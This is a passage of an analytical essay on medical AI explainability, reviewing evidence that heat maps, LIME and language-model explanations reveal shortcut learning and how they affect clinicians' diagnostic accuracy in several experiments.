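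Evidence about mechanisms matters most when doctors apply a result to people unlike those in the study. The chemical d-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but it does so through a protein that only male rats have, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer did not extend the finding to humans. The agency had no suitable human studies of benzo[a]pyrene. It still concluded that the chemical causes cancer in people, because the mechanism in animals was well understood and there was excellent evidence of a similar one in humans.

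Howick and others are sceptical about this kind of reasoning because knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, laboratory results may not hold in patients, and a drug can have opposite effects in different circumstances. They also suspect that anyone who knew enough about the new group to compare mechanisms would no longer need the original study. Williamson's answer to this last point is persuasive, since benzo[a]pyrene shows that the comparison can be informative when direct studies are missing. The other objections are good reasons to test conclusions about mechanisms whenever possible.

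A hospital using a flu model usually needs to support a claim about correlation rather than causation. For example, it can establish that "this model's predictions are right 80% of the time here" by counting the correct ones. Mechanisms become useful when the hospital wants to use the model on a new group. Suppose developers trained a model on young adults and found that it relies heavily on fever. A doctor who knows that frail older patients can have flu without fever would expect the model to miss many flu cases in that group, even before anyone had collected data on its accuracy there.

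That inference is a real benefit of explanation because it combines medical knowledge with knowledge of what the model uses. A general account of the model's inputs would be more useful here than one patient's colours, because the doctor is asking about a whole group. Swabs can then test the resulting prediction about the model's errors.

### Adopting, relying and acting

"Is the doctor justified?" combines three questions, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one. A hospital has to justify adopting the model, a doctor has to justify relying on it for a certain kind of patient, and somebody has to justify the decisions made about each individual patient.

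To adopt a model, the committee needs the evidence that London and Ghassemi emphasise: external validation, a comparison with what doctors already achieve, and preferably a trial showing that patients do better. Diagnostic accuracy alone can mislead, because a correct prediction may not change treatment or may lead to unnecessary treatment. The committee must also check that the model was tested on the task the hospital needs it for. A model that predicts who will die under ordinary care may not identify who needs care most. A well-known pneumonia model, for example, failed to do so for patients with asthma.

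To rely on the model for frail patients in their eighties, a doctor needs results from such patients that are recent enough to reflect current forms, equipment and viruses. If there are too few, knowledge of mechanisms can help the doctor judge whether results from younger patients are likely to apply. In the flu picture, "sneeze" appears in green as evidence for flu. This would be a reason to doubt the model for these older patients, since sneezing may count against flu at their age, but not a conclusive one, because the model may consider age and sneezing together.

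To act on a particular output, a doctor also needs facts about the patient and the consequences of being wrong. Durán and Jongsma say that a justified belief is necessary for acting but not sufficient. They imagine a reliable program that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others, also for safety, would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the prediction, and no further evidence about the program would settle their disagreement.

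The same model's answers can justify different actions. Starke and colleagues describe an approved program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and possibly abnormal. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal images but cleared only 36.4% of the normal ones. An image it clears gets an automatic report, and no radiologist looks at it. That is defensible because the program so rarely clears an abnormal image. An image it flags goes to a radiologist. Starting treatment based on the flag alone would be reckless, because the program also flags almost two-thirds of normal images.

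The hospital's validation study could justify using the model on the ward, and separate figures for older patients could justify taking its prediction for the 84-year-old man seriously. Whether to give him an antiviral would still depend on his condition and wishes.

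## Can highlights reveal that a model is unsound?

A model can do well in a validation study and still be unsound. It may have learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in real use. If the test patients come from the same hospital as the training data, the shortcut works for them too, so the model's accuracy won't reveal the problem. Highlights might reveal it by showing what the model relied on. This is the strongest practical use claimed for highlights, and it concerns the model as a whole more than any one patient.

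### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The model had got eight right and had misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

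At this point, 10 students trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 said it might be using the snow or the background. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

The explanations clearly helped, but nearly half the students had named the snow without them. No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations. The students also never saw a sound model, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have lowered their trust in one too.

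Another experiment used two classifiers that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The first had learned from accidental patterns in the data, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of its training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. The researchers trained the second after removing many such words by hand. The first scored 94.0% and the second 88.6% on held-back messages from the same newsgroups, but on web pages about the two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Anyone who chose by ordinary test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers who saw explanations from both, side by side, were good at picking the better one. Other workers marked irrelevant words for deletion, and after three rounds of about four minutes each, the retrained classifier did much better on the web pages.

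People need no special training to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, or that snow is not part of a wolf. The experiments involved no clinical models or clinicians. The researchers also knew which text classifier was better only because they had tested both on the web pages, which is a form of external validation. A team with such a test could choose the better classifier without explanations, but it would still need explanations or something similar to find out what was wrong with the other.

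Neither experiment tested the caption's claim that a person can judge a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues tested that with simulated users. They declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. LIME identified such predictions better than the alternatives. But the simulated users knew in advance which words to distrust, and the test did not measure whether the predictions were correct.

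### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known medical case began in the mid-1990s, when a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler formula. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

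Another model in the project consisted of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the team showed this rule to doctors at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. Hospitals considered asthma a serious risk factor and often sent such patients straight to intensive care. Patients with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier. They did better than average because of this care, and a model that rated them low-risk could have led a hospital to withhold it.

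The team inferred that the neural network must have learned the rule from the same data, though nobody had found the rule inside it. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. They thought it might also rate pregnant women as low-risk, because those women also received aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

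Their worry turned out to be reasonable. For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of interpretable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a person can inspect every part. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data. It had learned the asthma pattern, and it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Caruana adds heart disease to the list. He believes the old neural network had also learned to treat chest pain and heart disease as protective, but that nobody realised for two decades because the rule-based model had no rules about them.

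Alex London, by contrast, argues that the model was right if its task was to predict who would die under ordinary care, because patients with asthma who received that care did die less often. It would mislead only someone who used it for another purpose, such as deciding who can do without that care. The same problem can arise with other conditions, because every patient's outcome partly reflects treatment that the records may not describe. London sees this as another reason to restrict a model to the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

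Caruana concedes much of this. He says an insurer setting money aside for future care would want the lower figure for patients with asthma, whereas a doctor deciding whom to admit would not. But he concludes that people need to see what a model has learned before they can judge whether it suits their purpose.

London is right about what went wrong, and a careful team could have foreseen the general problem before training a model. But they could not have worked out from that reasoning which patients were in danger. Testing the model on held-back records would not have helped, because the patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive care. A clinical trial might have revealed the danger, but only by sending some of these patients home. The readable models identified particular illnesses beforehand, without putting anyone at risk.

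A highlight could have helped reveal the model's flaw in this story, although none was used. If a doctor had seen "asthma" in red, as evidence against dying, she would probably have objected. "History of chest pain" in red is easier to overlook, especially among several sensible reasons.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Models that read X-rays provide many more examples. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A neural network identified an image's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time. On images from the two sites combined, a program that ranked patients by hospital alone would have an AUC of 0.861. A pneumonia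 model trained on both sites reached 0.931 on new images from the same sites, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Testing at another hospital was enough to expose that weakness. The best argument for also using explanations comes from DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They copied other teams' method of building COVID-19 detectors, taking the positive X-rays mostly from figures in scientific publications and the negative ones from the NIH. The models could therefore use any difference between the two sources to tell positive X-rays from negative ones. They did very well on held-back images but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain.

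DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they frequently marked the letters that show which side of the body is which, as well as arrows, image edges and the shoulder region. To test whether such features affected the predictions, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They also found that both collections contained the same kinds of differences in how patients were positioned, so a model could use positioning as a shortcut and still do well in an external test. They therefore conclude that external validation alone may not be enough, and that explanation should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence supports the first conclusion well.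 It supports the second if "explanation" includes experiments like the marker swap, which gave stronger evidence of the fault than the heat maps did.

Occasionally a single heat map is enough to suggest that a model is unsound. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (2024) shows an X-ray for which a model correctly predicted a fracture, but the heat map lay over the patient's neck brace instead of the broken collarbone near the edge of the image. As with the brain scan and the eyeball, the model made the right diagnosis for the wrong reason. Neck braces are probably more common in patients with fractures, so the model may have learned to treat the brace as a sign of one. A radiologist could spot this at once.

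Other shortcuts are much harder to see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists visible shortcuts, including chest drains and the ink marks surgeons draw on skin, and less visible ones, including the make of an MRI scanner and subtle traces of a patient's age, sex or race. A heat map can only mark a place in the image, so if the clue is a faint texture spread across the whole scan, the map may cover the lungs and look sensible.

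### When nobody suspects the shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect their models before they looked at any maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when people don't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur in the background. For example, they added the tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to estimate age from the tag. They checked that the resulting models depended on the shortcut, and trained sound models for comparison.

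Four feature attribution methods could pick out the tag and the stripes when given images that contained them, but all four struggled with the blur. On images without the tag, the maps didn't show conclusively that the model depended on one, so an engineer who inspected only those images would probably have missed the fault. The methods also raised false alarms, since the maps tended to mark the tag even when the model was sound and ignored it.

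The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
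| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who hadn't been warned. This is a little harsh, because all three kinds of explanation moved the median rating from favourable to neutral, though a hospital might still buy a product rated neutral. Only the people who had been warned and who used concept tests went below neutral. In a concept test, somebody has to name a feature, such as stripes, before the method can measure how much the model responds to it.

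*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of models that have a shortcut with explanations of models that don't. This is useful for ranking explanation methods in a laboratory, but a hospital rarely has a shortcut-free version of the model it wants to check.

The false alarms may be the more serious problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the pictures. In one version, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, and the models learned to use it. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures with the same split but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. In a second version, the watermark appeared on half of the dogs and half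 of the cats, so it carried no information about the animal. In a third, the training pictures had no watermark.

Five attribution methods marked the watermark heavily in all three versions. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-finding filter that uses no model. Clark and colleagues say researchers should re-examine earlier success stories, since a map may have marked an artefact because it was conspicuous rather than because the model relied on it. LIME was not among the five methods and the pictures were not medical, but the side markers on an X-ray are also conspicuous. The objection about conspicuousness does not undermine DeGrave and colleagues' finding, because they changed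 the markers and saw the prediction change.

### Do heat maps point at the disease?

Some researchers compare heat maps with the areas that radiologists outline as diseased. They usually measure the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the map's brightest point falls inside the outlined area. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports hit rates for Grad-CAM heat maps on 520 findings from Stanford Hospital. A convolutional network, the type most often used for images, scored 57.5%, and a newer type called a vision transformer scored 38.1%. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, scored 88.8%. The convolutional network's hit rate ranged from 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital to 5.3% for thickening of the lung lining in Vietnam.

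Results for mammograms are similar. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review of 14 studies, cites a benchmark in which Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on this kind of test. None of the 14 studies measured how explanations affected the people reading the scans.

When a map highlights the wrong part of an image, the model may have used that part, or it may have used the right part and the map showed this inaccurately. A doctor who sees colour on the patient's shoulder can't tell which has happened, and only the first is a reason to distrust the model.

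Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether a prediction is more likely to be right when its map looks sensible. They trained two models on NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. When a model reported a disease, it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the model and the site. For each map, they compared the concentration of colour on the chest with an even spread over the image. For the convolutional network, the concentration was typically about 1.6 times the even level, whether the report was right or wrong.

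The table shows how well this measure separated correct reports from incorrect ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct report scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring would give 50%.

| Site | Concentration of the map on the chest | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 48.4% | 64.6% |
| Stanford | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Hanoi | 61.8% | 68.5% |

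Confidence was a modest guide to whether a prediction was right at all three sites, while the maps were useless at two of them. Combining the two measures never improved on confidence alone by more than about one percentage point, and in Hanoi it did worse. At the NIH, predictions with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so a rule fitted there counted concentration against a prediction. In Hanoi, predictions with more concentrated maps were wrong less often.

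In terms of the earlier table of flu predictions, a plausible map had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which usually lies in the chest, as it does when the disease is real. Their measure is crude, however. A radiologist might notice colour on the wrong part of the lung, and the study did not test any readers.

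### Same predictions, different explanations

Accurate models can also have different highlights even when their predictions are similar. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three kinds of neural network to recognise lung cancer on 1,190 CT scans from Iraq, with accuracies of 98.6%, 97.9% and 93.8%. The networks gave almost identical probabilities for each scan, with correlations of at least 0.99 between each pair. They then divided each scan into the same patches for all three networks and used LIME to give every patch a weight. The correlations between the networks' weights were only 0.22 to 0.25, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

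They conclude that the networks reached nearly the same diagnoses through fundamentally different visual reasoning. They may be right, since a tumour can alter a scan in several ways and each network could have learned a different one. But LIME can also give different weights for the same model on repeat runs. The study doesn't report how much LIME's results varied between runs on a single network, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from the networks and how much from LIME. Either way, a doctor could see any of three quite different highlights for the same scan and diagnosis, depending on which network the hospital had bought. At most one of them could closely match her own reasons, though the three predictions would be about equally reliable.

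Poudel and Veksler also report that when the networks were wrong, the highlighted patches lay mostly outside the lungs. If that held generally, a doctor could use highlights to catch errors. However, the test set contained only about a tenth of the scans, so the accuracies imply roughly a dozen errors across all three networks. Every scan also came from one dataset. Chapagai and colleagues looked for the same kind of pattern at three sites in their much larger study and found almost none that a doctor could use.

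### Auditing many cases or looking at one

Highlights have revealed unsound models mainly to developers and researchers who could examine many cases and then experiment. A method called SpRAy, described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), sorts many heat maps into groups that look alike. If the maps in one group centre on a corner of the image, the developer can check what is there. *RoentMod* (2025) points out that experts still have to review large sets of maps by hand to find shortcuts, and proposes editing X-rays artificially to see whether the prediction changes. According to CHAI, developers of brain-scan software removed eyes and skulls from the images before training because models had relied on them.

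Suppose a flu model has learned a shortcut that shows up in the highlights of 2% of patients. A developer who reviews 1,000 highlights will have about 20 examples, enough to notice that they resemble one another. A doctor who sees 20 flu predictions in a month has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one. If she sees one, she has nothing to compare it with, and the highlights could as easily reflect a quirk of the sampling or a sound model's response to an unusual patient.

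Strong evidence that a model relies on a shortcut may be enough to decide whether a hospital should use it, but not whether this patient has flu. The patient with the neck brace did have a fracture, and most of the wrong reports in the X-ray study came with maps centred on the chest. A doctor who notices a strange highlight should check the diagnosis another way and report the highlight to the people who maintain the model, who can gather other cases, change the suspect input and run the model again.

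## Do doctors decide better when they see explanations?

A strange highlight protects a patient only if the doctor notices it and then trusts the prediction less. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians do this in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They deliberately built biased models and showed some clinicians heat maps that should have revealed the bias, but the heat maps made very little difference.

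Experiments with other explanations have had mixed results, partly because they don't all measure the same thing. If doctors who see a prediction with an explanation do better than doctors with no AI, the prediction alone may be responsible. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare them with doctors who see only the prediction. They also have to separate the cases where the model is right from those where it is wrong. If a model is right four times out of five, anything that makes doctors follow it more often will usually raise their average accuracy, even if they are no better at telling when it is wrong.

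### Heat maps that should have exposed a bias

Jabbour's team recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. They had no AI for the first two patients and got 73% of their judgments right. For six more patients, they saw a model's predictions, and 226 of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

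Some predictions came from sound models and others from biased ones. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, so it would have predicted pneumonia for the 84-year-old man whatever was wrong with him. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Jabbour said the team meant these maps to be obvious and expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model.

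Compared with using no AI, a sound model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. So clinicians did much worse with the biased model even when heat maps showed that it was relying on bones. Most of the drop came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have.

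Explanations did lower trust in a bad model in the wolf experiment, but those students were only rating the model. Jabbour's clinicians were diagnosing patients, like the doctor in the caption, and each saw a biased model only a few times. Some may not have looked closely at the maps, and others may have noticed the coloured bones without realising that the model was responding to age.

The experiment was a web survey, and its participants were younger than clinicians in general. They also weren't specialists in reading X-rays, and a radiologist might have found the maps more useful.

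### Family doctors and skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of explanation in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports main figures from the published version that match those in the preprint.

The researchers asked 153 primary care physicians for their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Every physician saw a model's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations, but a different model made the predictions. The explanations were therefore post hoc, and they supported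 the prediction whether it was right or wrong.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing only the AI's prediction and confidence raised this by 25.8 percentage points, more than any version with explanations did. Written explanations raised it least, by 17.7 points. The 8.1-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the experiment doesn't show that written explanations do harm. But it also gives hospitals no reason to expect that adding them would improve diagnoses.

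Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. However, their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not fall much. A physician misled into replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would score the same as before.

Xu and colleagues also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task. They called participants "deferential" if they were correct only on images where the AI was also right, and they found more deferential participants among the students. But this measure has a similar weakness. Suppose a physician ignored the AI and diagnosed 11.5% of images correctly. The AI was wrong on two or three of her 12 images, and she would have about a three in four chance of misdiagnosing all of those and being counted as deferential. People who know less about skin disease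 will tend to meet the definition whether or not they follow the AI. This also weakens the study's finding that deferential physicians had been less accurate to begin with.

Written explanations may also have helped the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A doctor who can tell when she might be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague, but this experiment didn't allow either.

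### Lay people and moles

The same researchers asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether a photograph showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. This task was much easier, and people got 69.7% right without help and 75.8% with AI. The model was right on exactly ten of the 12 photographs each participant saw.

When the model was right, a bare prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 points and a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When it was wrong, the bare prediction lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and the written explanation lowered it by 21.1. Heat maps and similar images fell in between in both cases. Compared with a bare prediction, then, a written explanation gained 4.8 points on the model's right answers and lost 6.5 on its wrong ones. If the model is right for a share p of photographs, the overall effect of adding the explanation is:

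$$\text{net gain} = 4.8\,p - 6.5\,(1-p)$$

At the model's 83.3% accuracy in the experiment, this comes to an average gain of about 2.9 points. The gain falls to zero when the model is right about 58% of the time, assuming people would react to a worse model in the same way. Despite the average gain, the written explanations made people follow the model more when it was wrong as well as when it was right, contrary to the caption. The average also counts all errors equally, though mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole is far more dangerous than the reverse.

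Three dermatologists had rated the explanations, and those they rated poor still readily convinced people. The text seldom described anything that wasn't in the photograph. In one case, the model mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by correctly pointing out that the mole's two halves didn't match. Irregular moles can look like melanoma, just as other viruses can cause flu symptoms. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its text sound confident.

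### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

The best result for written explanations comes from specialists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

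- no AI;
- a short answer from the language model GPT-4, with little or no explanation;
- a list of five possible diagnoses, with a comment on each;
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer, though the lower end of that interval is close to zero (0.3 to 14.2). Neither the short answer nor the list significantly improved accuracy compared with no AI.

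Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists judge whether to follow GPT-4. But asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasons also changed its diagnoses. It got 80% of the cases right when it gave step-by-step reasons and 75% in the short format, a difference of one case in 20. That one case could account for up to about five of the 7.2 points.

The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. First, they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists then got 94.0% right with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the short answer, which was not a significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help may have mattered most. Second, the researchers analyzed all the cases with a statistical model that adjusted for whether the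 diagnosis and explanation were correct, and radiologists still did significantly better with the step-by-step format (p = 0.016). The format may well have some benefit of its own, but probably less than 7.2 points.

There is less evidence that the reasons helped radiologists catch errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% with the short answer. When both were right, they followed it in 90.8% of cases with the reasons and 90.1% with the short answer. The two groups were almost equally good at telling right advice from wrong.

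The two formats differed mainly when GPT-4 gave a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of these diagnoses in the step-by-step format and 81.2% in the short one. If they had been using the reasons to test the diagnosis, faulty reasons should have made them hesitate. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis and paid little attention to the explanation. That is good for accuracy, but it isn't the process the flu caption describes.

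Surprisingly, radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses followed GPT-4's first choice 80.0% of the time when both that choice and its explanation were wrong. Ploug and Holm complain that current explanations leave out rival diagnoses, which might suggest adding some to the flu picture. But Spitzer and colleagues think a list can look so complete that doctors stop considering anything outside it. The comparison between formats is rough, since GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each.

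The table compares the experiments by Jabbour, Xu and Spitzer. It gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having no AI.

| Participants and advice | Explanation | Prediction alone or short answer | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour: hospital clinicians, sound model | Heat map | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Jabbour: hospital clinicians, biased model | Heat map | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.2 |
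| Xu and colleagues: primary care physicians | Written | +25.8 | +17.7 | −8.1 |
| Xu and colleagues: lay people, model right | Written | +8.6 | +13.4 | +4.8 |
| Xu and colleagues: lay people, model wrong | Written | −14.6 | −21.1 | −6.5 |
| Spitzer and colleagues: radiologists | Step-by-step | +5.0 | +12.2 | +7.2 |

### Doctors who reject good advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring a model that is right. In Spitzer's experiment, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those who could read its answers. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with 125 participants from ten countries in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, and Yesil (2026) summarises it in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*.

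The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 other doctors and trainees. They checked the same 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with only the AI's prediction, and one with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans.

The participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. This is partly because 40 of the 50 scans came with correct advice and only ten with wrong. A doctor who rejected a fifth of the correct advice would make eight errors, while one who accepted half of the wrong advice would make five. So the result doesn't mean that doctors were better at resisting wrong advice than at accepting correct advice.

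Gaube and colleagues report that the annotations made participants less likely to reject right advice, and improved accuracy most on the harder scans that showed bleeding. Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28) for a correct diagnosis when the annotated advice was right. With such advice, a doctor who would get 80% of scans right alone would get about 88% right. But this compares annotated advice with no AI, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the annotations from that of the prediction itself. It also leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong. The annotations didn't significantly reduce reading time, probably because checking them takes effort.

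*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals, who worked on tasks such as reading knee MRI scans and heart traces. AI advice raised their average accuracy by only two points, and ignoring good advice was more common and more damaging than following bad advice. Both results give some support to Hatherley and colleagues' argument that a model helps patients only if doctors use it.

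### Showing the advice first

A hospital also has to decide when the doctor sees the AI's prediction. Xu and colleagues showed some participants the AI's advice before they answered, and others only after they had committed to a diagnosis. Among physicians given written explanations, seeing the advice first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. Among lay people, the average rise was 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

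Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an announcement from the lead author's department, concludes that doctors' ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because the deference measure has the weakness described above and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly once both had seen the same information.

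Other researchers have found advantages in showing the advice first. Cabitza (2023) reports that this order was associated with more accurate diagnoses than asking the doctor first, and with better results than doctors or AI achieved alone. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy but late ones had little effect.

These findings are compatible if doctors rely more on advice they see early, whether it is right or wrong. Showing the advice first would then help when the model is accurate and do harm when it is poor, much as written explanations did for the lay people.

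### What the reviews found

Few of these experiments are large enough to settle the question alone. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of the studies measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

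This count gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one, but the review also helps explain why the results were mixed. Two studies found that explanations made clinicians accept more of the AI's correct advice. In three, explanations made wrong advice more harmful. Elsewhere, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing it explain a wrong answer, which is what a good explanation should achieve. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers made up the AI's advice. The review's search ended in May 2025, before *Nature Medicine* and *npj Digital Medicine* published the studies by Xu and Spitzer.

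Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles on many subjects, including medicine. On average, people who saw predictions with explanations did better than people who had no help, but only slightly better than people who saw predictions alone. The second comparison covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

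The evidence that predictions help is stronger but also limited. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, and a model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with language models. They found that a clinician and a model together did not always do better than the model alone, and they call the evidence preliminary.

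All the main experiments used models that are now old. Jabbour's survey ran in 2022 and early 2023, the brain-scan participants did their readings in 2023, and GPT-4 and GPT-4V are several generations behind current language models. Newer models make fewer mistakes and may write better reasons. By the formula above, if the model were right 95% of the time, the lay people's gain from written explanations would rise from 2.9 points to about 4.2, even if they remained just as easy to mislead. Higher average accuracy with a newer model would therefore not show that its explanations help anyone catch its errors.

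### Why the results differ

Expertise probably explains some of the disagreement. In Zewe's MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. In another study, explanations of uncertain predictions helped experts but not non-experts.

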